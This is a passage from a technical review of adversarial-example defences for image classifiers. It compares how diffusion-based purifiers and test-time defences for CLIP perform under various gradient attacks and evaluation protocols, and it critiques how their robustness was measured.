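When they replaced the random reverse process with a deterministic one, clean accuracy rose slightly, to 90.79%, but robust accuracy dropped from 70.64% to 39.86%. They took this as evidence that randomness makes the defence stronger, but it could equally mean that AutoAttack is poor at attacking random defences. Later results support the second reading. *ADBM* (2024) uses an attack built for diffusion purifiers and reports robust accuracy of 45.83% with a random sampler and 41.21% with a less random one, a gap of less than five points compared with almost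 31 in the earlier test.

### Getting the gradient right

DiffPure is difficult to attack mostly because computing the gradient requires so much memory. Standard software computes a gradient through 100 denoising steps by storing every intermediate value inside a large network for every step. Lee and Kim's graphics processor, with 40 GB of memory, could store the values for 20 steps.

Nie and colleagues avoided storing the intermediate steps by using the adjoint method, which solves a second equation that retraces the purification backwards and accumulates the gradient. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver. They checked the method on a one-dimensional example with a known answer, where the error shrank as the solver's steps got smaller. This is a weak test of a method that is used on images with 3,072 values and has to compute gradients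 through a neural network.

Lee and Kim used a simpler approximation. A diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so they computed the attack's gradients on a shortened purifier that fits in memory, and then tested the pictures on the full one. This shortened purifier is called the surrogate process. The robust accuracy of DiffPure with the Wide-ResNet-28 now depends almost entirely on the attack:

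| Attack | Tested by | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack on the static model, transferred | Nie and colleagues | 89.58% |
| BPDA, averaged over random runs | Nie and colleagues | 81.40% |
| AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | Nie and colleagues | 70.64% |
| AutoAttack, surrogate gradients | Lee and Kim | 63.60% |
| PGD, surrogate gradients, averaged over random runs | Lee and Kim | 46.84% |

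The static model has a robust accuracy of 0.00%, so AutoAttack perturbed every picture that the network had classified correctly. DiffPure's high figure in the first row therefore can't come from pictures that AutoAttack returned unaltered, as the contrastive purifier's did. DiffPure does remove nearly all perturbations computed without taking it into account.

BPDA does little better, and *Shared Vulnerabilities* gives a convincing reason. BPDA assumes that a purifier leaves a picture nearly unchanged. This is true of a mild blur or JPEG compression, but a diffusion purifier substantially changes even clean pictures. In Lee and Kim's tests, replacing BPDA with direct gradients lowered GDMP's accuracy under attack from 75.59% to 24.06%, and that of Yoon and colleagues' score-based purifier from 66.91% to 33.48%. The accuracy of DISCO, a purifier that predicts clean colour values without a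 diffusion model, fell from 47.18% to zero.

DiffPure still gains about 47 points in accuracy under attack over its static model, far more than SOAP's 3.7. In Lee and Kim's tests, DiffPure's clean accuracy was 90.07%, about five points below the 94.78% of a conventionally trained network. But an adversarially trained Wide-ResNet-28 reached 66.01% accuracy under PGD and 87.51% on clean inputs, using a single forward pass.

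Lee and Kim also designed a better purifier. It adds and removes noise eight times, with little noise in the first rounds and more in the last, and averages ten such runs. This raised robust accuracy to 55.82%, still ten points below adversarial training. The purifier needs 4,700 denoising steps for each picture, 47 times as many as DiffPure. It beat the adversarially trained networks in the comparison only on ImageNet, with 42.15% against 39.11%. The attack on the purifier ran for only 20 steps there, compared with 200 on CIFAR-10, so the three-point lead may not be real.

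### One run or the worst of ten

*DiffAttack* (2023) attributes the failure of standard attacks against diffusion purifiers to vanishing or exploding gradients, memory use and randomness. A workable solution to the gradient and memory problems already existed. Randomness means that the same picture can get the right label in one run and the wrong one in the next, so a tester has to decide what counts as a successful attack.

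Suppose an attacked image of a horse is labelled deer in 10% of runs, and the runs are independent. If it is tested once, it will probably be classified correctly. If it is tested ten times, the chance that it is classified correctly in all ten runs is only $0.9^{10}$, or 35%. But if the defender takes a majority vote over ten runs, the answer will almost certainly be horse.

*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2025) measured robust accuracy in all three ways. Its attack computes exact gradients with checkpointing, which stores only the picture after each denoising step and recomputes the values inside a step when they are needed to compute the gradient. For a CIFAR-10 picture and 100 steps, this means storing about 300,000 numbers, which takes very little memory.

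Kassis and colleagues found faults in all the earlier implementations of checkpointing they examined. Some averaged over so few random runs that the gradients were mostly noise. A rounding error could make the backward pass evaluate the network at slightly different times from the forward pass. For guided purifiers, the code left out the gradient that flows through the guidance.

With one run per picture, they measured 48.05% for DiffPure, compared with 62.11% in a recent study that also used full gradients. But Lee and Kim had already reached 46.84% with their approximation, and *ADBM* gives 45.83%. Three groups thus agree to within about two points, which suggests that the one-run figure is close to the bottom. The way of counting makes a much larger difference. These results are for AutoAttack with up to 100 steps on 256 pictures:

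| Purifier and dataset | Clean, worst of several | Robust, worst of several | Clean, majority | Robust, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | 89.06% | 17.19% | 91.02% | 39.45% |
| GDMP, CIFAR-10 | 91.80% | 7.03% | 92.19% | 16.80% |
| DiffPure, ImageNet | 74.22% | 12.11% | 77.02% | 29.69% |

The classifiers are conventionally trained Wide-ResNets. The number of runs is ten on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet, where the budget is 4/255.

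Kassis and colleagues justify the worst-case count by pointing out that attackers can often try again. A spammer can resend a blocked message, and the purifier will draw new noise. This is a good argument against relying on a single run, but the count is harsh. The test checks ten runs after every attack step and stops at the first error, so a picture may have up to 1,000 chances to fail, compared with only ten when an attacker submits the final picture ten times.

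The majority vote is the fairer basis for comparing DiffPure with a static model because it comes closest to giving one stable answer per picture. With the vote, DiffPure gains 39 points over an undefended network but remains far below adversarial training. The standard error is about three points with 256 pictures. The vote multiplies prediction time by ten, to roughly 1,900 times that of the classifier alone.

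Kassis and colleagues also offer a theorem that gradient attacks on the full defence steer the diffusion model towards pictures that the classifier gets wrong. This contradicts the common idea that a diffusion model projects any input back onto natural pictures. The theorem describes what such an attack optimises, not how often it succeeds, so the argument depends on the experiments, which fit the theorem fairly well. Two attack strategies designed for diffusion purifiers, one of them *DiffAttack*, did no better overall than plain AutoAttack once all three used the corrected gradients.

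Faulty gradients greatly inflated the measured robustness of MimicDiffusion. This defence generates a new picture from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, so an attack that omits the guidance gradient has no useful information. The reported robust accuracy was 92.67%. When Kassis and colleagues restored the missing gradient, they measured 25.78% by majority vote over 128 runs and 2.73% for the worst run.

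Their last attack makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels and limits them with a measure of visual similarity instead of the usual maximum change per value. Noise hides such changes poorly, and DiffPure's majority-vote accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about 3%. This result can't be compared with figures for 8/255, but it weakens the claim that diffusion purifiers withstand unforeseen attacks.

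### In front of an adversarially trained classifier

All these gains are over a static model with no robustness. Nie and colleagues also put DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained network and, using AutoAttack and adjoint gradients, reported that the combination was more robust than the network alone.

Lee and Kim repeated the idea with PGD and direct gradients, on two adversarially trained networks:

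| Classifier | No purifier | 100 forward steps | 200 forward steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 55.32% | 54.02% | 51.52% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 69.03% | 58.24% | 52.97% |

The purifier lowers robust accuracy in all four cases. For the TRADES network at 100 steps, the loss of 1.3 points is barely larger than the variation between runs. For the stronger network, the loss is 10.8 points at 100 steps and 16.1 at 200.

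With more noise, the choice of classifier hardly matters. In another of Lee and Kim's experiments at 200 steps, a conventionally trained classifier with the purifier in front of it scored 50.43%, within three points of both robust classifiers. This is probably because adversarial training protects a classifier against changes of up to 8/255, while a purifier that the attacker can steer may change the picture by much more. The attacker then mainly targets the diffusion model, which has had no adversarial training.

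Lee and Kim used only five denoising steps in this test, and found that more steps make the defence somewhat more robust. The full DiffPure might therefore do less damage. In *ADBM*, increasing the steps from 10 to 100 with a conventional sampler raised robust accuracy by 4.8 points. An improvement of that size would make up the loss on the TRADES network, but less than half of the loss on the stronger one.

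### Training the purifier on attacks

If the diffusion model is the weak part, a defender can train it adversarially. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) alternates between using the classifier's gradients to find perturbations that survive purification and training the diffusion model to remove them. Because diffusion models expect Gaussian noise, the method reshapes the perturbations to resemble it before training. The training consistently made the purifiers more robust. The paper also argues that researchers should report the robustness that comes from randomness separately from the robustness that comes from purification, which would have made the early DiffPure results easier to interpret.

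Wesego and Rooshenas (2025), in *Adversary Aware Optimization for Robust Defense*, leave the diffusion model as it is and train a second model on perturbations. Their purifier searches for the picture $x$ that best explains the attacked picture $x_a$:

$$\max_{x}\; \log p(x) + \log p(x_a \mid x)$$

The first term comes from a diffusion model and is high for pictures that look natural. The second is high if the difference between $x_a$ and $x$ looks like something an attacker would add. Without this second term, or with plain Gaussian noise in its place, the purifier has no basis for treating a typical attack pattern differently from the horse's mane. Wesego and Rooshenas report strong robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 against a range of common attacks.

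Both methods lose part of the appeal of generative purifiers, because a purifier trained on generated attacks depends on the choice of attacks, just as adversarial training does.

A purifier can also get its picture of natural images from a variational autoencoder, which compresses each picture into a probability distribution over short codes and reconstructs the picture from a code. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Test-Time Defense with the Manifold Hypothesis*, start from the assumption that natural pictures lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. They derive sufficient conditions for resisting attacks and combine the learned surface with variational inference. The usual quantity in such inference is a lower bound on the log-probability of a picture,

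$$\log p(x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

where $z$ is the code. The first term rewards a good reconstruction and the second penalises unusual codes, so a picture that has been pushed off the surface should score badly on at least one of them.

Yang and colleagues (AAAI 2024) report robustness without adversarial training even when attackers know about the defence, though knowing about a defence can mean many things, as SOAP's auxiliary-aware attack showed. Simply passing pictures through a variational autoencoder is not enough. When Nie and colleagues tried this on photographs of faces at 16/255, BPDA reduced accuracy from 99.43% to zero.

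### The purifiers of 2026

Hoang and colleagues measured the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 among this year's purifiers, 69.08%, using BPDA. On the four purifiers that Lee and Kim re-tested, BPDA gave robust accuracies 33 to 52 points higher than direct gradients, so a test with direct gradients could lower the 69.08% substantially.

*TARO* has a better-tested claim. It builds on the adversary-aware method and replaces the single noise level at each step with two or three. A denoiser working at high noise returns a coarse picture $u_c$ with less of the attack and less detail. At low noise it returns a fine picture $u_f$ with more of both. The purifier moves the input towards

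$$u_c + \gamma\,(u_f - u_c)$$

If the clean red value is 120, the attacked value is 128, and the two denoisers return 118 and 126, then $\gamma = 0.5$ gives a target of 122 and $\gamma = 1.5$ gives 130. The second target is further from the clean value than the attacked value is. In the experiments, large values of $\gamma$ reduced robustness to l-infinity attacks but helped against l2 attacks, where the coarse picture alone corrected too little. *TARO* improves on earlier diffusion purifiers under l-infinity attacks without any training on attacks, and adding the learned model of perturbations improves its robustness further.

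Its tests include PGD, AutoAttack and the *DiffBreak* attack, and the attacker differentiates through the purifier's optimisation loop. That matters because the purifier treats its target as a constant when it updates the picture. An attacker who copies this shortcut gets a misleading gradient. With plain gradient descent and step size $\eta$, one update is

$$x_{i+1} = x_i - 2\eta\,\big(x_i - u(x_i)\big)$$

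where $u(x_i)$ is the target. If the attack treats $u$ as a constant, the derivative of the update is just $1 - 2\eta$ for every pixel. Over many updates the gradient shrinks, but its direction stays the one that BPDA would give, so the supposedly full-gradient attack is only BPDA under another name. The correct derivative also contains $2\eta\,\partial u/\partial x_i$, which describes how a change to the input moves the target.

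Tools for testing purification defences are still improving. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) computes exact gradients for iterative random purifiers using little memory, and covers both diffusion and energy-based purifiers.

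## Both approaches on CLIP

The classifiers in the earlier experiments learned a fixed list of classes from labelled pictures. CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million pictures with their captions instead, and it can sort pictures into whatever classes a user names. An image encoder $f$ turns the picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a text encoder does the same for a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a horse". CLIP then compares the directions of the embeddings. With $t_c$ for the embedding of class $c$'s description, the probability of that class is

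$$p_c = \frac{\exp(\cos(f(x), t_c)/0.01)}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(f(x), t_j)/0.01)}$$

Dividing by 0.01 magnifies small differences. If the cosine similarity is 0.28 for horse and 0.25 for deer, CLIP gives horse a probability of about 95%, but an attacker only has to close a gap of 0.03.

In *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) found that CLIP labels 85.12% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly without any training on that dataset. Ten steps of PGD at 4/255 reduce this accuracy to 0.43%. Most work on CLIP uses a budget of 4/255 or 1/255, both smaller than the usual 8/255.

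### What adversarial fine-tuning does to CLIP

Few groups could afford to repeat CLIP's training with an attack inside every step. Normal training of such a model can already cost millions of dollars, as Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *TAPT*, point out. Researchers therefore fine-tune only the image encoder, on a much smaller labelled dataset. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) gives the objective of the best-known method, TeCoA, which is the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues with text embeddings in place of a last layer:

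$$\min_{\omega} \sum_i \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} -\log \frac{\exp\big(t_{y_i}^\top f_\omega(x_i+\delta_i)\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(t_j^\top f_\omega(x_i+\delta_i)\big)}$$

A variant, PMG-AFT, adds loss terms that keep the model close to the original CLIP. FARE, from *Robust CLIP* (2024), uses no labels.

Xing and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on Tiny ImageNet and tested it on 16 other datasets. TeCoA raised clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet from 57.64% to 70.86%, but average clean accuracy on the other datasets fell from 61.51% to 40.25%. On photographs of food it fell from 83.88% to 29.98%. The fine-tuned model lost much of the generality that makes people choose CLIP. FARE kept a higher average of 51.02% but was less robust.

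### Counterattacks on the picture

Xing and colleagues' defence, the test-time counterattack (TTC), purifies the picture and leaves CLIP unchanged. SOAP and its relatives correct the picture by lowering a loss. TTC instead pushes the picture's embedding as far as possible from where it started:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le 4/255} \lVert f(x+\delta) - f(x) \rVert_2$$

The idea is that an attack traps the image in a bad region of the embedding space, and that CLIP's own encoder can move it out. But the objective doesn't include the correct class, so the image may end up in another wrong class.

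On a clean picture such a push can only do harm, so TTC first checks whether it should act. It adds random noise $n$ and measures how far the embedding moves, relative to its length:

$$\tau = \frac{\lVert f(x+n) - f(x) \rVert}{\lVert f(x) \rVert}$$

Xing and colleagues found that CLIP's embeddings of attacked pictures change unusually little under small noise, which they call false stability. TTC measures this relative change as $\tau$. If $\tau$ is at least 0.2, TTC keeps the noisy picture and stops. Otherwise it takes two PGD steps, or five in the tests at 4/255, and averages the perturbations from all steps, with most of the weight on the last (87% when there are two steps).

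The table gives averages over the 16 datasets. For the larger budget, Xing and colleagues also fine-tuned the comparison models with the larger budget.

| Method | Clean, set-up for 1/255 | Robust, 1/255 | Clean, set-up for 4/255 | Robust, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.51% | 2.70% | 61.51% | 0.09% |
| TeCoA | 40.25% | 26.54% | 35.57% | 10.03% |
| PMG-AFT | 42.30% | 28.76% | 37.58% | 10.70% |
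| FARE | 51.02% | 20.00% | 46.17% | 3.67% |
| Averaging over crops and flips | 61.79% | 33.28% | 61.79% | 7.79% |
| TTC | 59.75% | 39.17% | 55.99% | 20.63% |

TTC has the highest robust accuracy at both budgets, although at 1/255 simply averaging CLIP's predictions over nine crops and flips comes within six points. Accuracy on clean pictures falls slightly on average, but on ImageNet it falls from 59.69% to 49.39% with two steps and to 34.00% with five.

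The attacker in these tests knows CLIP's weights but doesn't know about the TTC defence. The defender used more steps against the larger attack budget, which in practice requires guessing that budget. Xing and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend at most three steps when the attack is unknown. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) avoids this guess by choosing the strength of the correction for each picture based on the picture's response to noise.

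### Tuning the prompt for each picture

The model-side defences adjust the prompt, the words around the class name. The text encoder represents "a photo of a" as a short sequence of vectors, which gradient descent can change like any other parameters. Changing them moves the text embeddings $t_c$, which act as the weights of a classifier's last layer. Both defences below adjust the vectors separately for each image, much as test-time training updates an encoder.

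TAPT, the method of Wang, Chen and colleagues, can also tune extra vectors that go into the image encoder. It doesn't start from ordinary prompts but from prompts that had adversarial training on ImageNet, so it isn't free of training. For each test picture it makes 63 randomly cropped and flipped copies, keeps the tenth of the 64 views with the most confident predictions, and takes one gradient step on

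$$L = L_{\text{entropy}} + \alpha L_{\text{adv}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{clean}}$$

with $\alpha = 0.5$. The entropy term is the entropy of the average prediction over the views it kept. The other two terms compare the mean and variance of the features in each layer with values stored from ImageNet, one set computed with adversarially trained prompts and one with normally trained prompts.

TAPT then restores the starting prompt before the next picture. Restoring it only after every 32 pictures raised robust accuracy on ImageNet from 49.92% to 51.62%, but lowered the average on ten other datasets from 47.85% to 44.50%. Without any reset, accuracy fell to 0.48% on ImageNet and an average of 3.79% on the other ten. Wang and colleagues recommend a reset after every picture, partly because an attacker could otherwise poison the prompt for later users.

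At a perturbation budget of 1/255, TAPT gains an average of 36.6 points under AutoAttack over the same kind of prompts without test-time tuning. The attacker computes the perturbation before the tuning, and this shows in the results. On Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects, the fixed prompts score 65.3% under PGD and 57.1% under AutoAttack. With TAPT, the scores are 79.0% and 80.3%. AutoAttack, normally the stronger attack, is thus weaker than PGD here, as it was when Mao and colleagues transferred it to their purifier.

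R-TPT, from Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *R-TPT*, uses 64 views too, but needs no adversarial training. Its loss comes from splitting the entropy of the average prediction $\bar p$ over $B$ views into two parts:

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_b H(p^b) + \frac{1}{B}\sum_b \mathrm{KL}(p^b \,\|\, \bar p)$$

The KL part measures how much the views disagree with their average. Suppose CLIP gives an attacked image of a horse a probability of 0.98 for deer, and gives a cropped copy, where the attack is weaker, 0.30 for deer and 0.70 for horse. The average for deer is 0.64. The entropy of the average prediction is 0.65, of which 0.35 comes from the uncertainty of the single views and 0.30 from their disagreement. Lowering the disagreement pulls the copy's prediction towards deer. Sheng and colleagues therefore drop the KL part and lower only the entropy of each view, so the copy's prediction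 can move further towards horse. TAPT keeps the KL part because its entropy term is that of the average, $H(\bar p)$.

R-TPT takes one tuning step on the most confident views of a picture, then computes a weighted average of the predictions from all views. A view gets more weight if its embedding is close to those of its nearest neighbours, so the attacked original gets a weight near zero. R-TPT tunes for each picture independently of the others.

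It is this averaging, more than the prompt tuning, that makes R-TPT robust. On ImageNet and four variants of it, at 1/255, Sheng and colleagues removed one part at a time:

| Parts in use | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.2% | 0.3% |
| Prompt tuning | 47.2% | 0.7% |
| Plain averaging | 42.7% | 29.5% |
| Weighted averaging | 44.8% | 33.4% |
| Weighted averaging and prompt tuning | 47.1% | 35.4% |

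Tuning the prompt adds two points when combined with weighted averaging and almost nothing when used alone. This makes sense because the attack moves the image embedding, while R-TPT's tuning can only move the text embeddings. R-TPT is therefore a weak test of model adaptation, regardless of its score.

### The 2026 comparison

Kim and Um (2026), in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, tested all three defences and their own, MAC, against 100 steps of PGD at 4/255. MAC extends TTC to two views of the picture, the original and a slightly rotated, shifted or blurred copy. It scales each view's counterattack by how strongly the embedding reacts to a further alteration, then averages the predictions. MAC therefore acts on pictures that react strongly to alterations, whereas TTC acts on pictures that react weakly to noise.

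These are averages over ten datasets, and the attacker always targets CLIP without its defence:

| Defence | Changes | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 58.9% | 0.0% | 0.06 |
| TTC | Picture | 56.6% | 6.8% | 0.08 |
| MAC | Picture | 58.7% | 45.2% | 0.14 |
| TAPT | Prompt | 60.4% | 12.3% | 3.57 |
| R-TPT | Prompt | 59.3% | 37.5% | 6.73 |

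TAPT ran on a different version of CLIP because its stored feature values exist only for that version. MAC scores 58.6% on it, so the gap between TAPT and MAC is even wider than it looks. TTC's 6.8% is far below the 20.63% that Xing and colleagues measured at the same budget. However, the datasets differ, the attack here takes ten times as many steps, and Kim and Um used default settings, which may mean two counterattack steps instead of five.

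The times in the table are approximate. Sheng and colleagues needed 0.58 seconds per picture for R-TPT, less than a tenth of the time in the table, and Wang and colleagues measured at most 0.17 extra seconds for TAPT. Su and Balogh (2025), in *ATAC*, measured 0.92 seconds for R-TPT and 0.02 for TTC. All agree that prompt tuning is much slower, partly because it handles one picture at a time.

The supplement to *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* adds adversarially fine-tuned CLIP, on five datasets and under ten steps of PGD. It leaves out TAPT and R-TPT, and copies every figure except MAC's from Xing and colleagues. Su and Balogh tested R-TPT and their own defence, ATAC, on the same five datasets with the same budget and number of steps. Averaging their results gives the missing rows:

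| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 67.13% | 0.15% |
| TeCoA | 47.77% | 12.95% |
| PMG-AFT | 50.79% | 15.14% |
| FARE | 57.75% | 6.53% |
| TTC | 64.39% | 23.93% |
| R-TPT | 64.41% | 36.71% |
| MAC | 66.55% | 36.83% |
| ATAC | 64.31% | 86.56% |

R-TPT and MAC perform equally well in this test, although MAC led by almost eight points in the other. The ranking is too unstable to show whether changing the image or the prompt works better, especially as both defences also average over views.

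The last row looks suspicious because ATAC, which shifts a picture's embedding along its average difference from the embeddings of five altered copies, does 22 points better on attacked pictures than on clean ones. Su and Balogh traced this to the PGD attack, which pushes a picture directly away from its true label. The perturbation therefore reveals that label, giving a defence that reverses the push a hint that clean pictures lack. When the researchers made PGD aim for a particular wrong class instead, ATAC's average on six datasets fell from 81.36% to 35.44%. Other defences that undo perturbations may also benefit from this hint.

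Xing and colleagues' fine-tuned models are probably weaker than they need to be, because they were trained against two-step attacks. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) notes that TeCoA does better when trained against ten-step attacks with a different optimiser. The TeCoA model that Sheng and colleagues tested scores 15.8% on pictures of pets at 4/255, compared with 3.71% for the one Xing and colleagues trained.

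The comparison only shows how the defences perform against an attacker who computes a perturbation on the public CLIP model and ignores any defences. R-TPT and MAC protect many pictures from this attacker and keep nearly all of CLIP's clean accuracy, while fine-tuning loses a good deal of it. Sheng and colleagues argue that this attacker is the realistic one, since most companies use one of a few public CLIP models and the attacker can't see what they add. That may be true of casual attackers, but others will soon learn about a popular defence with public code.

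Newer papers report higher scores in the same kind of table. *Towards Fine-Grained Robustness* (2026) presents another prompt-tuning method, which beats R-TPT by 5.0 points, and *SS-TPT* (2026) scores the quality of each view so that it needs only a few. These margins are small compared with the differences between test set-ups. Anti-adversaries, the purifier that increases CLIP's confidence in its first prediction, scores 0.32% on CIFAR-10 in Xing and colleagues' test at 4/255 and 78.5% in *Backdoor as Probe* (2026), which uses a different version of CLIP.

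### Attacks that take the defence into account

Xing and colleagues sketch an adaptive attack on TTC that approximates the counterattack by a single step and differentiates through it, but they give no results. Su and Balogh ran two adaptive attacks on TTC on six datasets. They credit one to Xing and colleagues but describe it differently, as a search for pictures whose embeddings the counterattack barely moves. This attack lowered TTC's robust accuracy from 16.46% to 1.28% and took 0.15 seconds per picture. ATAC's robust accuracy fell from 76.67% to 7.21% under an attack that Su and Balogh designed for it. Judging by the percentages, they seem to have used only 240 pictures per dataset, but that is enough to show drops this large.

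Kim and Um attacked MAC with PGD and BPDA through the whole defence. The table compares this attack with others on the same ten datasets. DI²-FGSM is a version of PGD that randomly resizes the image at each step so the perturbation doesn't depend on exact pixel positions.

| Attack | R-TPT | TTC | MAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on CLIP | 37.5% | 6.8% | 45.2% |
| Carlini-Wagner on CLIP | 41.4% | 42.3% | 47.5% |
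| AutoAttack on CLIP | 43.4% | 8.4% | 47.4% |
| DI²-FGSM on CLIP | 20.8% | 5.1% | 21.3% |
| PGD with BPDA on MAC | 36.2% | 2.4% | 17.5% |

MAC's accuracy is 17.5% when the attacker knows about it, less than half of its headline figure. Even this is probably too high, because BPDA ignores the shifts in MAC's copies and so applies the gradient from a shifted copy to the wrong pixels. The shifts can be up to 4% of the picture's width, about nine pixels at CLIP's usual input size. Shifts and rotations are easy to differentiate exactly, and an attacker who did this and averaged over more copies would have a better gradient.

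R-TPT's 36.2% in the bottom row comes from images made to fool MAC, so it doesn't count as an adaptive test. The DI²-FGSM row is more informative. That attack uses no knowledge of R-TPT, yet random resizing alone cuts R-TPT's accuracy almost in half, presumably because the perturbations also survive in the altered copies. A tailored attack would average gradients over the same kinds of alteration that R-TPT uses, and could largely ignore the prompt tuning, which contributes little. Neither Sheng and colleagues nor Kim and Um tried this, and Wang and colleagues didn't attack TAPT through its tuning step either.

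### Gains on adversarially fine-tuned CLIP

A defender can also run these methods on CLIP after adversarial fine-tuning, which comes closest to putting a purifier in front of a robust classifier. The figures are averages over 16 datasets for TTC and over seven of Sheng and colleagues' eight datasets for R-TPT. The R-TPT averages leave out the eighth dataset, aircraft, because its robust column repeats the clean accuracies.

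| Fine-tuned model | Defence | Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | TTC | 1/255 | 40.25% → 39.81% | 26.54% → 29.06% | 2.5 points |
| PMG-AFT | TTC | 1/255 | 42.30% → 41.89% | 28.76% → 30.81% | 2.1 points |
| FARE | TTC | 1/255 | 51.02% → 49.92% | 20.00% → 33.85% | 13.9 points |
| TeCoA | R-TPT | 4/255 | 37.3% → 34.5% | 14.0% → 23.9% | 9.8 points |

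TTC adds most to FARE, the least robust of the three models. Xing and colleagues argue that fine-tuning makes the encoder much less sensitive to small changes in the picture, so the counterattack has little effect. Fine-tuning also makes $\tau$ useless for deciding when to counterattack, so the defender has to keep the original encoder for that purpose. All three combinations score below TTC on ordinary CLIP, which reached 39.17% against the same kind of attack.

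For R-TPT, plain averaging over the views reaches 22.0%, so weighting and prompt tuning together account for about two of the 9.8 points. TAPT has no row because Wang and colleagues tested it with adversarially trained prompts rather than a fine-tuned encoder.

Every gain in the table was measured under a transfer attack, and one of Sheng and colleagues' results shows how weak such attacks can be. Their TeCoA model has the same clean accuracies in two tables, but its average robust accuracy over all eight datasets is 32.2% in one and 13.1% in the other. This is probably because they computed the perturbations for the higher figure on ordinary CLIP and those for the lower figure on the fine-tuned model itself. Neither they nor Xing and colleagues attacked a fine-tuned model together with its test-time defence.
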